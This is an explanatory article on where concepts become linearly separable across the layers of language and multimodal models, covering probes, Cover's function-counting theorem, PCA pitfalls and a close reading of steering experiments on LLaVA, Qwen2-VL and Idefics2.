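# Linear separability of concepts across the layers of language and multimodal models

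## Concepts, layers and linear separability

Two sets of points in a plane are linearly separable if some straight line has all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other. In three dimensions a plane replaces the line, and in higher dimensions a hyperplane does. Researchers use this property to study what information a neural network represents internally. They run the network on many inputs and treat the numbers it computes for each input as a point. They then label each point by whether a certain concept applies to the input, and look for a hyperplane that separates the two groups. A concept here is any property that can serve as a label, such as a colour, an emotion, the truth of a sentence, or an answer word like "yes".

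A concept may be separable at one layer of a network but not at another. Anyone monitoring a model for a concept therefore needs a layer where the concept is readable, and anyone editing the model's internal numbers to change its behaviour has to choose which layer to edit. Published results differ on where separation is clearest. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found that separation in image classifiers improved almost steadily up to the last layer, while Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that studies of language models tend to find it clearest in the middle layers.

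### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. To produce text, it picks a next token, appends it to the sequence and runs again. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary. These vectors all have the same length, D, which is often 4,096 in models with seven or eight billion parameters.

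The vectors then go through a stack of L layers. A layer has two parts: an attention part, which brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes the vector at each position on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector and pass on the sum. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, give the step in a form equivalent to

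h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l),

where h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of the attention part and f(l) is the output of the feed-forward network. The vector after the last layer is therefore the original embedding plus every update along the way. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the stream holds at one token position after one layer. Since layers only add, whatever an early layer contributes stays in the sum until a later layer adds something that cancels or swamps it.

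*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how a model turns its last activation into a prediction. The model normalises the activation vector to a standard scale, then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each vocabulary token. This gives one score, or logit, per token. Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

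Intermediate activations have the same length as the final one, so a researcher can apply the model's last step to them too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this technique, called the logit lens. It turns the activation at layer 10, for example, into a provisional ranking of next tokens, though rankings from early layers may be noisy.

Models differ in their number of layers, so comparisons between them use normalised depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers, L. Layer 24 of 32 has a normalised depth of 0.75. "Late" means roughly the last quarter of the layers.

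### Where images come in

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes in images or sound. It usually has three components. In the open model LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, which follows this design, a vision encoder extracts visual features from the image, a projector maps them into the space of the language model's text embeddings, and a language model, Alibaba's Qwen3, generates the answer (*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5*, 2025). The projector, also called a connector, may be a small feed-forward network or something more elaborate such as the Q-Former, according to *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025).

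The connector is meant to align the visual features with the language model's representations of text. As part of this, it converts the encoder's vectors from their original length to length D. In the models that Zhu and colleagues examine, the converted vectors then join the text embeddings in a single sequence, and the language model processes both with the same layers. An image thus becomes a run of extra token positions in the residual stream. Models that take in sound generally do the same with an audio encoder.

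In a multimodal model, both the encoder and the language model have layers, so a layer number alone may not identify a place in the model. The number usually refers to the language model unless a study specifies otherwise. The position also matters. A researcher can read an activation at an image position, at a word of the question or at the last token before the answer, and separation at one position does not imply separation at another.

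### A boundary between two classes

Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, define linear separability through a vector w and a threshold: the product w·h must exceed the threshold for every point h in one class and fall below it for every point in the other. Writing b for minus the threshold gives the usual form:

w·h + b > 0 for activations with the concept,

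w·h + b < 0 for activations without it.

Here w·h means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and b shifts the hyperplane away from the origin.

Suppose each activation had only two entries. Three inputs with the answer "yes" give (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 0), and three with the answer "no" give (1, 2), (0, 3) and (2, 4). With w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the score is the first entry minus the second. The "yes" points score 2, 2 and 5, and the "no" points score −1, −3 and −2, so the line where the two entries are equal separates the classes.

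In some arrangements, no line can separate the two classes. For example, if one class contains (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the other contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), both classes have the same average, (0.5, 0.5). The average of a class must lie on the same side of a separating line as its points, so (0.5, 0.5) would have to lie on both sides, which is impossible.

A nonlinear transformation can make the classes linearly separable in such cases. If one class forms a disc and the other a ring around it, no straight line separates them, but adding the squared distance from the centre as a third coordinate lifts the ring above the disc, and a flat plane fits between them. The layers of a network are also nonlinear transformations, which explains how a concept can become separable partway through without any new information. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, a theorem of information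 theory under which a later stage of processing cannot hold more information about the input than an earlier one. They illustrate the difference between information and usable form with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw code. The code contains no less information, but only the photograph would let a person recognise the lion in time to escape.

In a transformer, the inequality applies to all token positions taken together. A single position can gain information because attention brings it in from other positions. For example, if every prompt in a set ends in a colon and the model does not add a position vector to the embedding, the colon enters the first layer as the same vector for every prompt. The prompts can then be separated at that position only in later layers.

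### Probes, means and principal components

Researchers test for separability by fitting a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activations. Fitting adjusts w and b to reduce the prediction error and leaves the model unchanged. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the term, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. With the standard training loss, the problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. A difference between two layers is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the fitting.

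They measured probe error across the layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, using the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On validation images, a probe on the raw input was wrong 99 per cent of the time. The error fell to 87 per cent after the fourth block of layers, 57 per cent after the twelfth and 31 per cent after the sixteenth and last. ResNet-50 was itself trained on these labels, so the rise in linear separability towards the output is less surprising than it would be for a concept outside the training objective.

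The difference-of-means vector gives a direction without any fitting, so it takes less computation. It is the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it. In the example above, the "yes" mean is (4, 1) and the "no" mean is (1, 3), so the vector is (3, −2), which points in roughly the same direction as w = (1, −1). In real models the two directions can differ considerably, because the difference of means ignores how widely each class spreads. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats separability along the difference-of-means line separately from separability along the direction of a fitted classifier.

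Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a set of activations varies most and projects the activations onto them, usually onto two for plotting. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025), such plots show prompts with positive and negative emotions as distinct clusters at the final layer of models with more than 3,000 dimensions. PCA does not use the labels, so it cannot have produced this separation by fitting them. However, a concept that accounts for little of the variation may be separable even if the plot does not show it.

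Steering uses a direction to change the output. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h + αs,

where s is the steering vector, often a difference of means, and α is the steering strength. The effect on a probe at the same place is easy to calculate: the score w·h + b rises by α times w·s. In the two-dimensional example w·s is 5, so adding s once takes the "no" point (1, 2) to (4, 0) and its score from −1 to 4. Whether the model's answer changes as well depends on what the remaining layers do with the altered activation, and the arithmetic is silent on that. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) notes that almost all such methods steer at one layer, picked by probing or by trial, on the tacit assumption that the place to read a concept is also the place to change it.

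### Why separating the training points proves little

A hyperplane in thousands of dimensions is extremely flexible. The electrical engineer Thomas Cover worked out how flexible in the 1960s. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), Cover counted the ways of dividing N points into two classes that a hyperplane through the origin of a d-dimensional space can realise. The count is

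C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ].

The formula for C(N, d) holds for points in general position, which means that no d of them are linearly dependent. Probes normally have an offset b, so their boundaries need not pass through the origin. Appending a constant 1 to every activation turns b into one more weight, so the count for a probe in D dimensions is C(N, D + 1), as *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) explains. In the plane, general position then means that no three points lie on one line.

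In the plane, the formula gives 8 for three points, which is every possible labelling, and 14 out of 16 for four points. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that cannot be separated are those that pair opposite corners, as in the impossible case above. Whenever N is at most D + 1, the sum covers all the binomial coefficients, so the count is 2 to the power N and every labelling is separable. At N = 2(D + 1), exactly half of the labellings are separable.

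When D is 4,096, any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position is linearly separable, including a random one. A researcher with 300 prompts will therefore find a hyperplane that perfectly separates "yes" from "no", and would also find one after shuffling the labels. With 8,000 points, the formula gives a random labelling about a 98 per cent chance of being separable. That chance falls below 50 per cent beyond 8,194 points and is practically zero by 9,000.

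Real activations are unevenly distributed. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out that the general-position assumption usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional sets, and that fewer labellings are then separable. The number of points at which half the labellings remain separable drops to twice the smallest dimension spanned by the set's components. For activations confined to 200 dimensions, that number would be about 400. This weakens the warning somewhat, but many probing datasets are no larger than that.

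Cover also examined what a separating hyperplane implies for a new point. The point's classification is ambiguous if two hyperplanes both separate the training set but put the point on opposite sides. This always happens for random labels on points in general position when there are no more points than dimensions. Cover notes that this result leaves out the tendency of real classes to cluster. A held-out test is informative because a probe that classifies new examples correctly has picked up some regularity in how the classes lie, which random labels lack. The emotion study in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* went further and tested its probes on emotions absent from training. Accuracy was clearly higher in models with more than 2,000 dimensions. The same comparison on training points would have meant little, because more labellings are separable in larger spaces,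 whatever the labels are.

A probe may achieve high held-out accuracy by recognising something simpler than the concept, such as the identity of each word, and memorising the right label for it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising words. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

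Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with parts of speech as the real task. A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on the control labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so it gained only 0.1 points in accuracy while memorising far more. The linear probe's accuracy was slightly higher at ELMo's first layer than at its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher at the second (31.4 against 26.0), so which layer appears best can depend on whether researchers subtract the control accuracy.

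A probe's control should match the shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into a run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To rule this out, one of the controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in question beat this control. The average margin in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was 0.284 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B.

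### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, underlies most of this work. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that the papers differ in what they mean by it.

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis holds that all the features a network uses are linear directions. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B provide counterexamples, since both represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak form holds that some features are linear directions. Plenty of evidence supports it, but no result could refute it, because a feature that isn't a linear direction doesn't rule out others that are.

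The causal form comes from Park and colleagues (2024) and concerns pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen". It combines three claims: the differences within such pairs lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a steering vector can change it. Park and colleagues showed that these claims fit together under a suitable definition of the inner product, but their proof covers only the last layer.

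Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, divide the hypothesis differently, into linear representation and linear accessibility. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Linear accessibility means that a feature's strength can be read by taking the dot product of the activation with a probe vector. The vector that stores a feature can differ from the probe that reads it. For example, if "cat" is stored as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), the probe (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly, because its dot product is 1 with the "cat" vector and 0 with the "happy" vector. The probe (0, 1) likewise reads "happy". But steering by adding the "cat" probe instead of the "cat" vector would lower the reading for "happy" by 1.

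Making features linearly accessible also takes more dimensions than just storing them. If at most k of m features are active at once, and decoding may be nonlinear, they can be stored in a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k). Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding needs roughly k² in place of the factor k. A model may therefore represent a feature linearly even though no linear probe can read it accurately.

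### What a claim has to name

Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can be judged true or false only for a specified model, layer (more exactly, location, including the token position), concept and dataset. Changing any of these can change the result. For example, GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one. The concept "gender" has meant the change from "king" to "queen" in one study and biased sentences about nurses in another.

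Lee and colleagues call a concept linearly represented if some linear map of the activation predicts the label with an average error at or below a stated tolerance. For a classifier, that error is one minus its accuracy, so a probe that is right 95 per cent of the time meets a tolerance of 5 per cent. Perfect separation is the case of zero error.

This definition covers only whether a concept is present. A model may carry a concept in separable form without using it, and no probe can rule that out. To show use, Lee and colleagues require an intervention in which the researcher changes the concept in the activation and the output changes as it would under a real change of the concept. Steering experiments are tests of this kind. Failure to separate a concept linearly is only limited evidence that it is absent, because a nonlinear probe sometimes recovers what a linear one misses, as White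 and colleagues (2021) found for sentence structure.

The four items also determine which results can contradict each other. For example, one experiment might find that an answer word is most clearly separated at the last layer of a multimodal model, while another finds that truth is most clearly separated halfway up a text-only model. Both can be right, because the experiments differ in model, concept and dataset.

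## Yes and no in LLaVA: separation that appears with depth

Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues plotted the activations behind "yes" and "no" answers at several layers of a multimodal model, and the two groups were more clearly separated in deeper layers. The plots appear in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, a paper from the 2025 computer vision conference ICCV. It mainly studies how fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task, changes the concepts inside the model. Separability matters here because every method in the paper changes a concept by adding a vector to the activations, which can only work well if activations with different concepts lie in different places.

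### Which activations the plots contain

The model is LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. It combines the image encoder CLIP, a two-layer connector and the language model Vicuna-1.5, which has seven billion parameters and 32 layers. "Late" refers to Vicuna's layers from about layer 24 on.

The questions come from VQAv2, a dataset of questions about photographs with human answers. VQAv2 sorts the answers into three types: yes/no ("Is the giraffe taller than the grass?"), number ("How many towels?") and other ("What color is the airplane?"). The plots cover one pair of answers from each type: "yes" and "no", "1" and "3", and "white" and "black".

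The method of collecting activations comes from an earlier paper by largely the same group, *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024), where they developed it for image captions. They start from a word, such as "dog", and keep the images for which the word occurs in both the model's caption and a human-written one. For each image, they record the residual stream at the first position where the model outputs the word.

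The recorded activation is the one at the last token of the prompt, one position before the first word of the answer. A language model predicts each token from the position before it, so this is the activation from which the model predicts an initial "yes".

The ICCV paper does not state which token position its yes/no plots use. If the method carries over unchanged, the plots show activations at the last prompt token. An experiment in the supplement to *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* is consistent with this. The team tried to change "white" answers to "black" by adding a steering vector at different sets of positions. Steering only the generated tokens had little effect, and including the last prompt token made the effect much larger. Steering all the text tokens worked better still, and steering the image tokens as well worked best. A one-word answer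 evidently depends on the activation at the last prompt token, though this doesn't prove that the plotted activations come from there.

In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, Khayatan and colleagues use the same rule as for captions, counting a sample for a word only if the word is in both the correct answer and the model's response. "Yes" is thus a label for what the model is about to output rather than for what the image shows, since "yes" to a question about a giraffe and "yes" to a question about a boat may have nothing else in common. The rule also leaves out every question that the model got wrong. Some of those probably had activations near the boundary, so the plots may show a cleaner separation than a sample of all questions would.

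### From layer 1 to layer 29

Khayatan and colleagues report that "yes" and "no" separate more clearly in deeper layers, as do the number and colour pairs. Their PCA plots colour each point by answer. The plots for "yes" and "no" cover layers 1, 3, 11, 19, 25 and 29, at normalised depths of 0.03, 0.09, 0.34, 0.59, 0.78 and 0.91, so only the last two layers are late. The plots for the number and colour pairs begin at layer 11.

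Khayatan and colleagues write that activations for different concepts are "almost linearly separable", and that this seems to hold "at least for the last MLLM layers" (an MLLM is a multimodal large language model). Some points may therefore fall on the wrong side of the dividing line, and the claim leaves open whether earlier layers also separate the concepts.

Khayatan and colleagues weakened their claim between versions. In January 2025, they wrote that the near-separation "validates the linear representation hypothesis" for multimodal models. The supplement to the ICCV version says it does so "to some extent". Both versions cite earlier work on text-only models in support, including a study of Othello-GPT, a small model that predicts moves in a board game.

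All three pairs are answer words, which would tend to separate late anyway because the unembedding matrix has to give the chosen word a higher logit than the alternatives. The plots don't cover concepts from the image or the question, such as whether the photograph contains a boat. They also stop at layer 29, while the main steering experiments are at the last layer.

### Turning one answer into another

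To change "yes" into "no", Khayatan and colleagues compute a steering vector by subtracting the average activation for "yes" answers from the average for "no" answers at the same layer. They then add this vector to every activation at that layer. The steering strength α is 1 by default, so the average "yes" activation moves exactly onto the average "no" activation. The vector also shifts the activations for all other questions, including those about numbers and colours, because the method doesn't restrict it to questions whose answer was "yes".

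The vectors come from VQAv2's training questions, and the test uses 5,000 of its validation questions. In a separate test, Khayatan and colleagues found that a vector computed from about 50 examples already steers the model effectively and that the gains level off after about 500. This is plausible if the two class averages are far apart, since a small sample then gives a good estimate of the direction between them.

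They tested the same three changes on two other multimodal models, Qwen2-VL-Instruct and Idefics2. The table shows accuracy on the question type each vector targets, before and after steering, and the change in how often the model gave the original and the target answer.

| Model and steered layer | Change | Accuracy on that type (%) | Original answer | Target answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, last layer | yes → no | 90.82 → 69.03 | −828 | +828 |
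| LLaVA-1.5, last layer | 1 → 3 | 58.47 → 54.52 | −215 | +144 |
| LLaVA-1.5, last layer | white → black | 71.10 → 58.36 | −98 | +441 |
| Qwen2-VL, layer 23 | yes → no | 95.20 → 64.96 | −900 | +901 |
| Qwen2-VL, layer 23 | 1 → 3 | 77.31 → 41.68 | −187 | +291 |
| Qwen2-VL, layer 23 | white → black | 74.67 → 68.27 | −92 | +176 |
| Idefics2, layer 25 | yes → no | 93.77 → 64.96 | −906 | +907 |
| Idefics2, layer 25 | 1 → 3 | 62.57 → 39.23 | −104 | +118 |
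| Idefics2, layer 25 | white → black | 73.77 → 64.33 | −95 | +396 |

In LLaVA, the first vector turned 828 "yes" answers into "no". Yes/no accuracy fell from 90.82 to 69.03 per cent, which is mostly the intended effect, since the purpose was to change answers that were usually right. On about 1,860 yes/no questions, this fall of 21.8 points is a net loss of about 405 correct answers, or roughly half the number of changes. The loss is smaller than the number of changes because some of the original "yes" answers were wrong, and because VQAv2 gives credit for an answer that only a minority of its annotators chose.

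LLaVA's yes-to-no vector had small side effects on questions it was not meant to change. Accuracy fell from 58.47 to 56.82 per cent on number questions and from 71.10 to 68.99 per cent on other questions. The model also gave 55 fewer answers of the type "other".

Qwen2-VL and Idefics2 started with different yes/no accuracies, but both ended at exactly 64.96 per cent. Any models that answered "no" to every yes/no question would get the same score, whatever their other abilities, so the simplest explanation is that the vector removed every "yes" in both models. LLaVA ended only four points above that score. On this reading, the vector makes a model answer "no" regardless of the image, rather than making it reconsider the image and reach the opposite answer.

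In Qwen2-VL, the effect also spread to questions that do not call for a yes or no. The number of yes/no answers rose from 1,861 to 3,034, while answers of the type "other" fell from 2,343 to 1,176. Accuracy on those questions dropped from 74.67 to 40.83 per cent. The same vector produced about 510 extra yes/no answers in Idefics2, compared with 23 in LLaVA. The effect was therefore less well targeted in Qwen2-VL and Idefics2 than Khayatan and colleagues report for LLaVA.

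The colour vector is poorly targeted even in LLaVA. "White" answers fell by 98 but "black" answers rose by 441, so at least 343 of the new "black" answers replaced something other than "white". As a result, accuracy on questions of the type "other" fell by almost 13 points. With the number vector, "1" answers fell by 215 but "3" answers rose by only 144, so at least 71 answers changed from "1" to something other than "3". Only the "yes" and "no" counts changed by equal amounts, on questions where practically no other answers are possible.

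Khayatan and colleagues acknowledge that steering should affect only the questions that originally got the answer being changed, and that it often does so but not perfectly. Raising α makes the target answer more frequent, but also makes it appear on more questions for which the original answer was never correct. This follows from the geometry, because the average "yes" activation reaches the "no" average at α = 1 and overshoots it at higher values.

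### Answer types and clusters

The same method can target a whole type of answer. Khayatan and colleagues computed each steering vector by subtracting the average over random samples from the average over answers of the desired type. Without steering, LLaVA gave 366 yes/no answers, 122 numbers and 494 other answers on a smaller set of questions. The yes/no vector raised yes/no answers to 557, and the number vector raised numbers to 201. The vector for other answers raised them only from 494 to 501. That type covers colours, objects, places and much else, and it made up half of the random samples, so the two averages may have differed little.

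In a further experiment, the team found directions without choosing the answers in advance. They applied K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points into clusters without using labels, to the activations for each answer type. They then tested how the vector from each cluster centre to every other centre changed the model's answers. One vector turned 181 of the model's 204 "yes" answers into "no" and lowered accuracy by less than one point on number questions and on other questions. Another produced 36 more answers of "4", and a third produced 162 more answers of "red".

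This supports the PCA plots, because K-means also works without labels and responds mainly to large differences between activations. If some clusters correspond to particular answers, the answer must account for a good part of those differences. The support is limited because Khayatan and colleagues picked out the vectors with the strongest and most specific effects. Some of the vectors they show favour two answers at once, such as "yellow" and "orange", "3" and "4", or "white" and "blue".

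Clusters also worked better than a single average for making captions gender-neutral. The team compared one vector from gendered to neutral captions with a set of vectors, each linking a gendered cluster to its nearest neutral cluster. Of 794 gendered terms in LLaVA's captions, the single vector made 232 neutral and the set made 632. For Qwen2-VL, the numbers were 134 and 300 of 926. This suggests that gendered activations do not all differ from neutral ones in the same direction.

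### Which layer to steer

To choose which layer of LLaVA to steer, Khayatan and colleagues computed a separate vector at each layer, added it at that layer, and counted the answers. They tested vectors for changing "yes" to "no" and "1" to "3". Steering changed more answers in deeper layers, and in the last layers it had little effect on accuracy for other types of question. The last layer performed best on validation questions, so the main results use it.

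After the last layer, only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix remain, so no later attention can carry a change from one position to another. The vector is added at all positions, but only the addition at the last prompt token affects the first word of the answer. In effect, steering at this layer adjusts the logits directly. At layer 5, the image and the question still hold the information that determines the answer, and 27 more layers can bring it to the last position. What those layers add can therefore cancel a change made at an early layer.

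The authors suggest that clearer separation "might explain" why steering works better in deeper layers. The layer test does not establish this, because deeper layers have clearer separation but are also closer to the output, and the test does not distinguish the effects of the two.

The group's choices for other tasks and models also show that the last layer is not best in general. For image captions, they found layer 20 of 32 best, at a normalised depth of 0.63, which is below the late range. For a safety vector in Qwen2-VL, they used layer 19 of 28 (0.68). For the answer changes in the table, they used layer 23 of 28 in Qwen2-VL (0.82) and layer 25 of 32 in Idefics2 (0.78). The 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL both have 28 layers.

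The caption experiment used 3,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. Khayatan and colleagues steered the captions towards colours, places or sentiments. The number of captions mentioning a colour rose from 1,309 to 2,561, a place from 430 to 796, and a sentiment word from 2 to 48. A middle layer probably works better here because a caption consists of many words, and a vector at the last layer makes the same few words more likely at every step, whether or not they fit the sentence. A change at layer 20 passes through twelve more layers, which process it together with the rest of the caption. Steering with α well above 1 still damaged the text. The match with human captions dropped sharply, and some captions only repeated one or two words.

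The safety vector is meant to correct a weakness of multimodal models, which can respond less safely when a harmful request includes an image. On 733 harmful requests, Qwen2-VL gave an unsafe response 358 times when an image conveyed part of the request and 105 times when the request was only text. The vector is the average activation for safe responses without an image minus the average for unsafe responses with one. Adding it at layer 19 reduced unsafe responses from 45 to 5 in a test of 100. The model still answered 100 harmless requests about how to prevent the same activities, although the automatic check misclassified three of the answers as refusals. The two groups of activations differ in whether there was an image as well as in safety, so the vector probably reflects both. The paper includes no separability plot for safety and doesn't explain why layer 19 was chosen.

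The fine-tuning experiments also show a trend with depth. The team fine-tuned models on captions about colours, places or sentiments. For each cluster of activations in the original model, they computed the average change from fine-tuning and added it to the cluster's centre. They then compared the words decoded from the shifted centre with those decoded from the matching fine-tuned centre. The shift made the two sets of words more similar, and the effect was larger at deeper layers among the six tested, from layer 1 to layer 31. The layer comparison used a captioning model with fewer image tokens instead of LLaVA. The team decoded the words with the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens, which is noisy in early layers, so part of the trend may come from the measurement.

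### What a PCA plot can and cannot show

If a line separates two groups in a PCA plot, a hyperplane separates the same points in the full space. A point h has plot coordinates p₁·h and p₂·h, where p₁ and p₂ are the principal directions. A line in the plot has the form c₁(p₁·h) + c₂(p₂·h) + b = 0. Setting w = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ turns this into w·h + b = 0, the equation of a hyperplane.

A separation in two dimensions is also much harder to get by chance than one in thousands of dimensions. A line in a plane can produce only about 90,000 of the 2³⁰⁰ possible labellings of 300 points, by Cover's formula. PCA also finds its two directions without using the labels. So if "yes" and "no" form two groups in the plot at layer 29, the difference between them is real, at least for the questions in the plot.

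The plot shows that the answer must be one of the largest sources of variation at that layer. This is a stronger property than separability, because a concept can be perfectly separable without being a large source of variation.

Suppose each activation has three entries. The first averages +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class. The other two don't depend on the answer, and each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The plane where the first entry is 0 lies five standard deviations from each class average, so it misclassifies about one point in 3.5 million if the values are normally distributed.

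PCA ranks directions by variance, the square of the standard deviation. With equal numbers of "yes" and "no", the variance of the first entry is 1² + 0.2² = 1.04 and that of each of the other two is 100, so the first entry accounts for about 0.5% of the total. A two-dimensional PCA plot would show the other two entries, with the "yes" and "no" points mixed together in one round cloud. The averages would have to move from ±1 to about ±10 before the answer appeared in the plot. This change would barely help a probe, which was already almost never wrong.

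Overlap in a PCA plot is not evidence that two classes are inseparable. The plots at layers 1 to 19 don't show whether the answer is absent from those layers or present but small compared with everything else.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* measured a case of this in models that take in text, sound and images. The labels were five emotions, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20. It first averaged each activation over its tokens and assigned it to the class with the nearest average. The accuracy was only 0.24 to 0.40, because one or two principal components dominated all the class averages. The same method reached more than 0.90 after whitening, a linear transformation that gives every direction the same variance and removes the correlations between them.

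Whitening cannot have created the separation because, as with the plot, any hyperplane that separates the classes after a linear transformation corresponds to one that separates them before it. So the emotions were about as linearly separable in the raw activations, but a method that relies on plain distances could not detect this.

The three-entry example shows how such a gap arises. With 25 examples of each answer, the two class averages differ by about 2 in the first entry. The other entries are unrelated to the answer, but their standard deviation is 10, so their averages typically differ by about 2.8 by chance. The vector between the averages therefore points mostly in irrelevant directions, and assigning new points to the nearest average is right only about 52 per cent of the time. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation leaves a difference of about 2 in the first entry but reduces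 it to about 0.3 in the others, and accuracy rises above 99 per cent. A difference-of-means steering vector from a small sample has the same weakness wherever irrelevant variation is large. About 50 examples suffice in LLaVA, which is consistent with strong variation between yes and no in its late layers.

The horizontal axis of the plots for "yes" and "no" also widens with depth, by about 240-fold between layer 1 and layer 29. It runs from about −0.2 to 0.3 at layer 1, −0.4 to 0.4 at layer 3, −4 to 6 at layer 11, −20 to 40 at layer 19 and −40 to 80 at layer 29. The plots for numbers and colours widen in a similar way from layer 11 on.

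Two mixed groups separate only if the distance between them grows faster than the spread within them. Growth in scale alone is not enough, because multiplying every activation at a layer by 240 would change the numbers on the axes but not the arrangement of the points. The late plots thus indicate that the later layers add a contribution that depends on the answer and is large enough to stand out against everything else accumulated in the residual stream.

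It is still reasonable to think the answer is really absent from the earliest layers. If the activations come from the last token of the prompt, they all begin as the same vector, because every LLaVA prompt ends with the marker that opens the model's turn. The small range at layer 1 fits this. A single layer of attention is also hardly enough to work out whether a giraffe is taller than the grass.

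Layers 11 and 19 are harder to judge. By then the model may have computed the answer and stored it in a direction with little variance, or it may still be combining the question with the image. A linear probe trained at each layer and tested on new questions would distinguish the two cases, but Khayatan and colleagues report no held-out separability score for any layer. If the probe were already accurate at layer 11, the later plots would show variance growing along the answer direction, and the answer would have become separable well before the last quarter of the model.

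## Why the last layer separates the next word

Alain and Bengio found that separation in image classifiers improves with depth. An image classifier ends in a linear layer that gives each class a score, and training raises the score of the correct class. Their explanation is that this directly pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, while any separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

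Some linear separability appears even without training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8 to 2 per cent across layers that still had random weights. After training, error fell at almost every layer.

Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2019), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, trained every layer of an image classifier directly for linear separability. They trained one layer at a time, giving each its own temporary linear classifier and freezing the layers below. The resulting network outperformed AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012. To match the stronger VGG-11 trained in the usual way, they had to add hidden layers to the temporary classifiers. So a network can work well if each layer separates the classes as far as it can, but it works better if the lower layers are free to compute features that help later layers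 separate the classes.

### The boundary between "yes" and "no"

A language model also ends in a linear layer, the unembedding matrix. Its classes are the tokens of the vocabulary. Write w_yes and w_no for the columns that belong to "yes" and "no", and h for the activation after the last layer at the position that predicts the answer. Suppose a researcher collects questions that the model answers with one of these two words, and labels each activation with the model's own answer. If the model always picks the token with the highest logit, it answers "yes" exactly when

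(w_yes − w_no) · norm(h) > 0.

This is a flat boundary for norm(h), the normalised activation. Researchers usually probe h itself, so it matters whether normalisation bends the boundary. Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models use RMS normalisation, which divides the activation by its root mean square r(h) and multiplies each entry by a learned gain:

norm(h) = g ⊙ h / r(h), where r(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_D²) / D).

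The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Since r(h) is always positive, dividing by it cannot change the sign of the score. Moving the gains over to the word vectors gives u = g ⊙ (w_yes − w_no), and the condition becomes

u · h > 0.

This is the equation of a hyperplane through the origin. At the last layer, activations labelled by the model's own answer are therefore linearly separable by construction. The same would be true of an untrained model with random weights, so a perfect probe score here is not evidence of what the model has learned.

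Older models such as GPT-2 use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned offset. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it keeps the boundary flat. The offset can add a constant to the difference between the two logits. Multiplying through by the standard deviation turns that constant into a term that varies with h, so the boundary for h may curve slightly, although the boundary for norm(h) is still flat.

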